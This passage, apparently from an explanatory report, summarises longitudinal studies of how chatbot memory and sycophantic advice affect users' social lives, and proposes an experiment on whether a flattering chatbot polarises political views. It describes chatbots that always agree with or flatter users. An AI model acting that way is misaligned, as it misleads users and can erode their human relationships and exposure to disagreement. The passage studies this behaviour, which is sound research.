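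After five days, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or remembered only their conversations, were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. If this carries over to politics, they might discuss it less with friends and hear less disagreement, particularly if the chatbot always agreed with them. People whose chatbot had a profile from the questionnaire showed no such decline, so the effect may depend on how the chatbot works.

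Akbulut and colleagues describe two other long studies. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats made people see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more appealing or change their social and emotional health. Ibrahim and colleagues found that continued exposure to sycophantic advice made people less satisfied with their human interactions.

These studies suggest that effects on relationships can develop over days or weeks, but they don't measure whether flattery makes political views more extreme. Researchers could test this on a platform like the one used for basic income, by giving some people a chatbot with a sycophantic prompt and others the default chatbot for eight weeks. They would need to record how often each person discussed politics, and measure extremity and certainty as well as average opinion.
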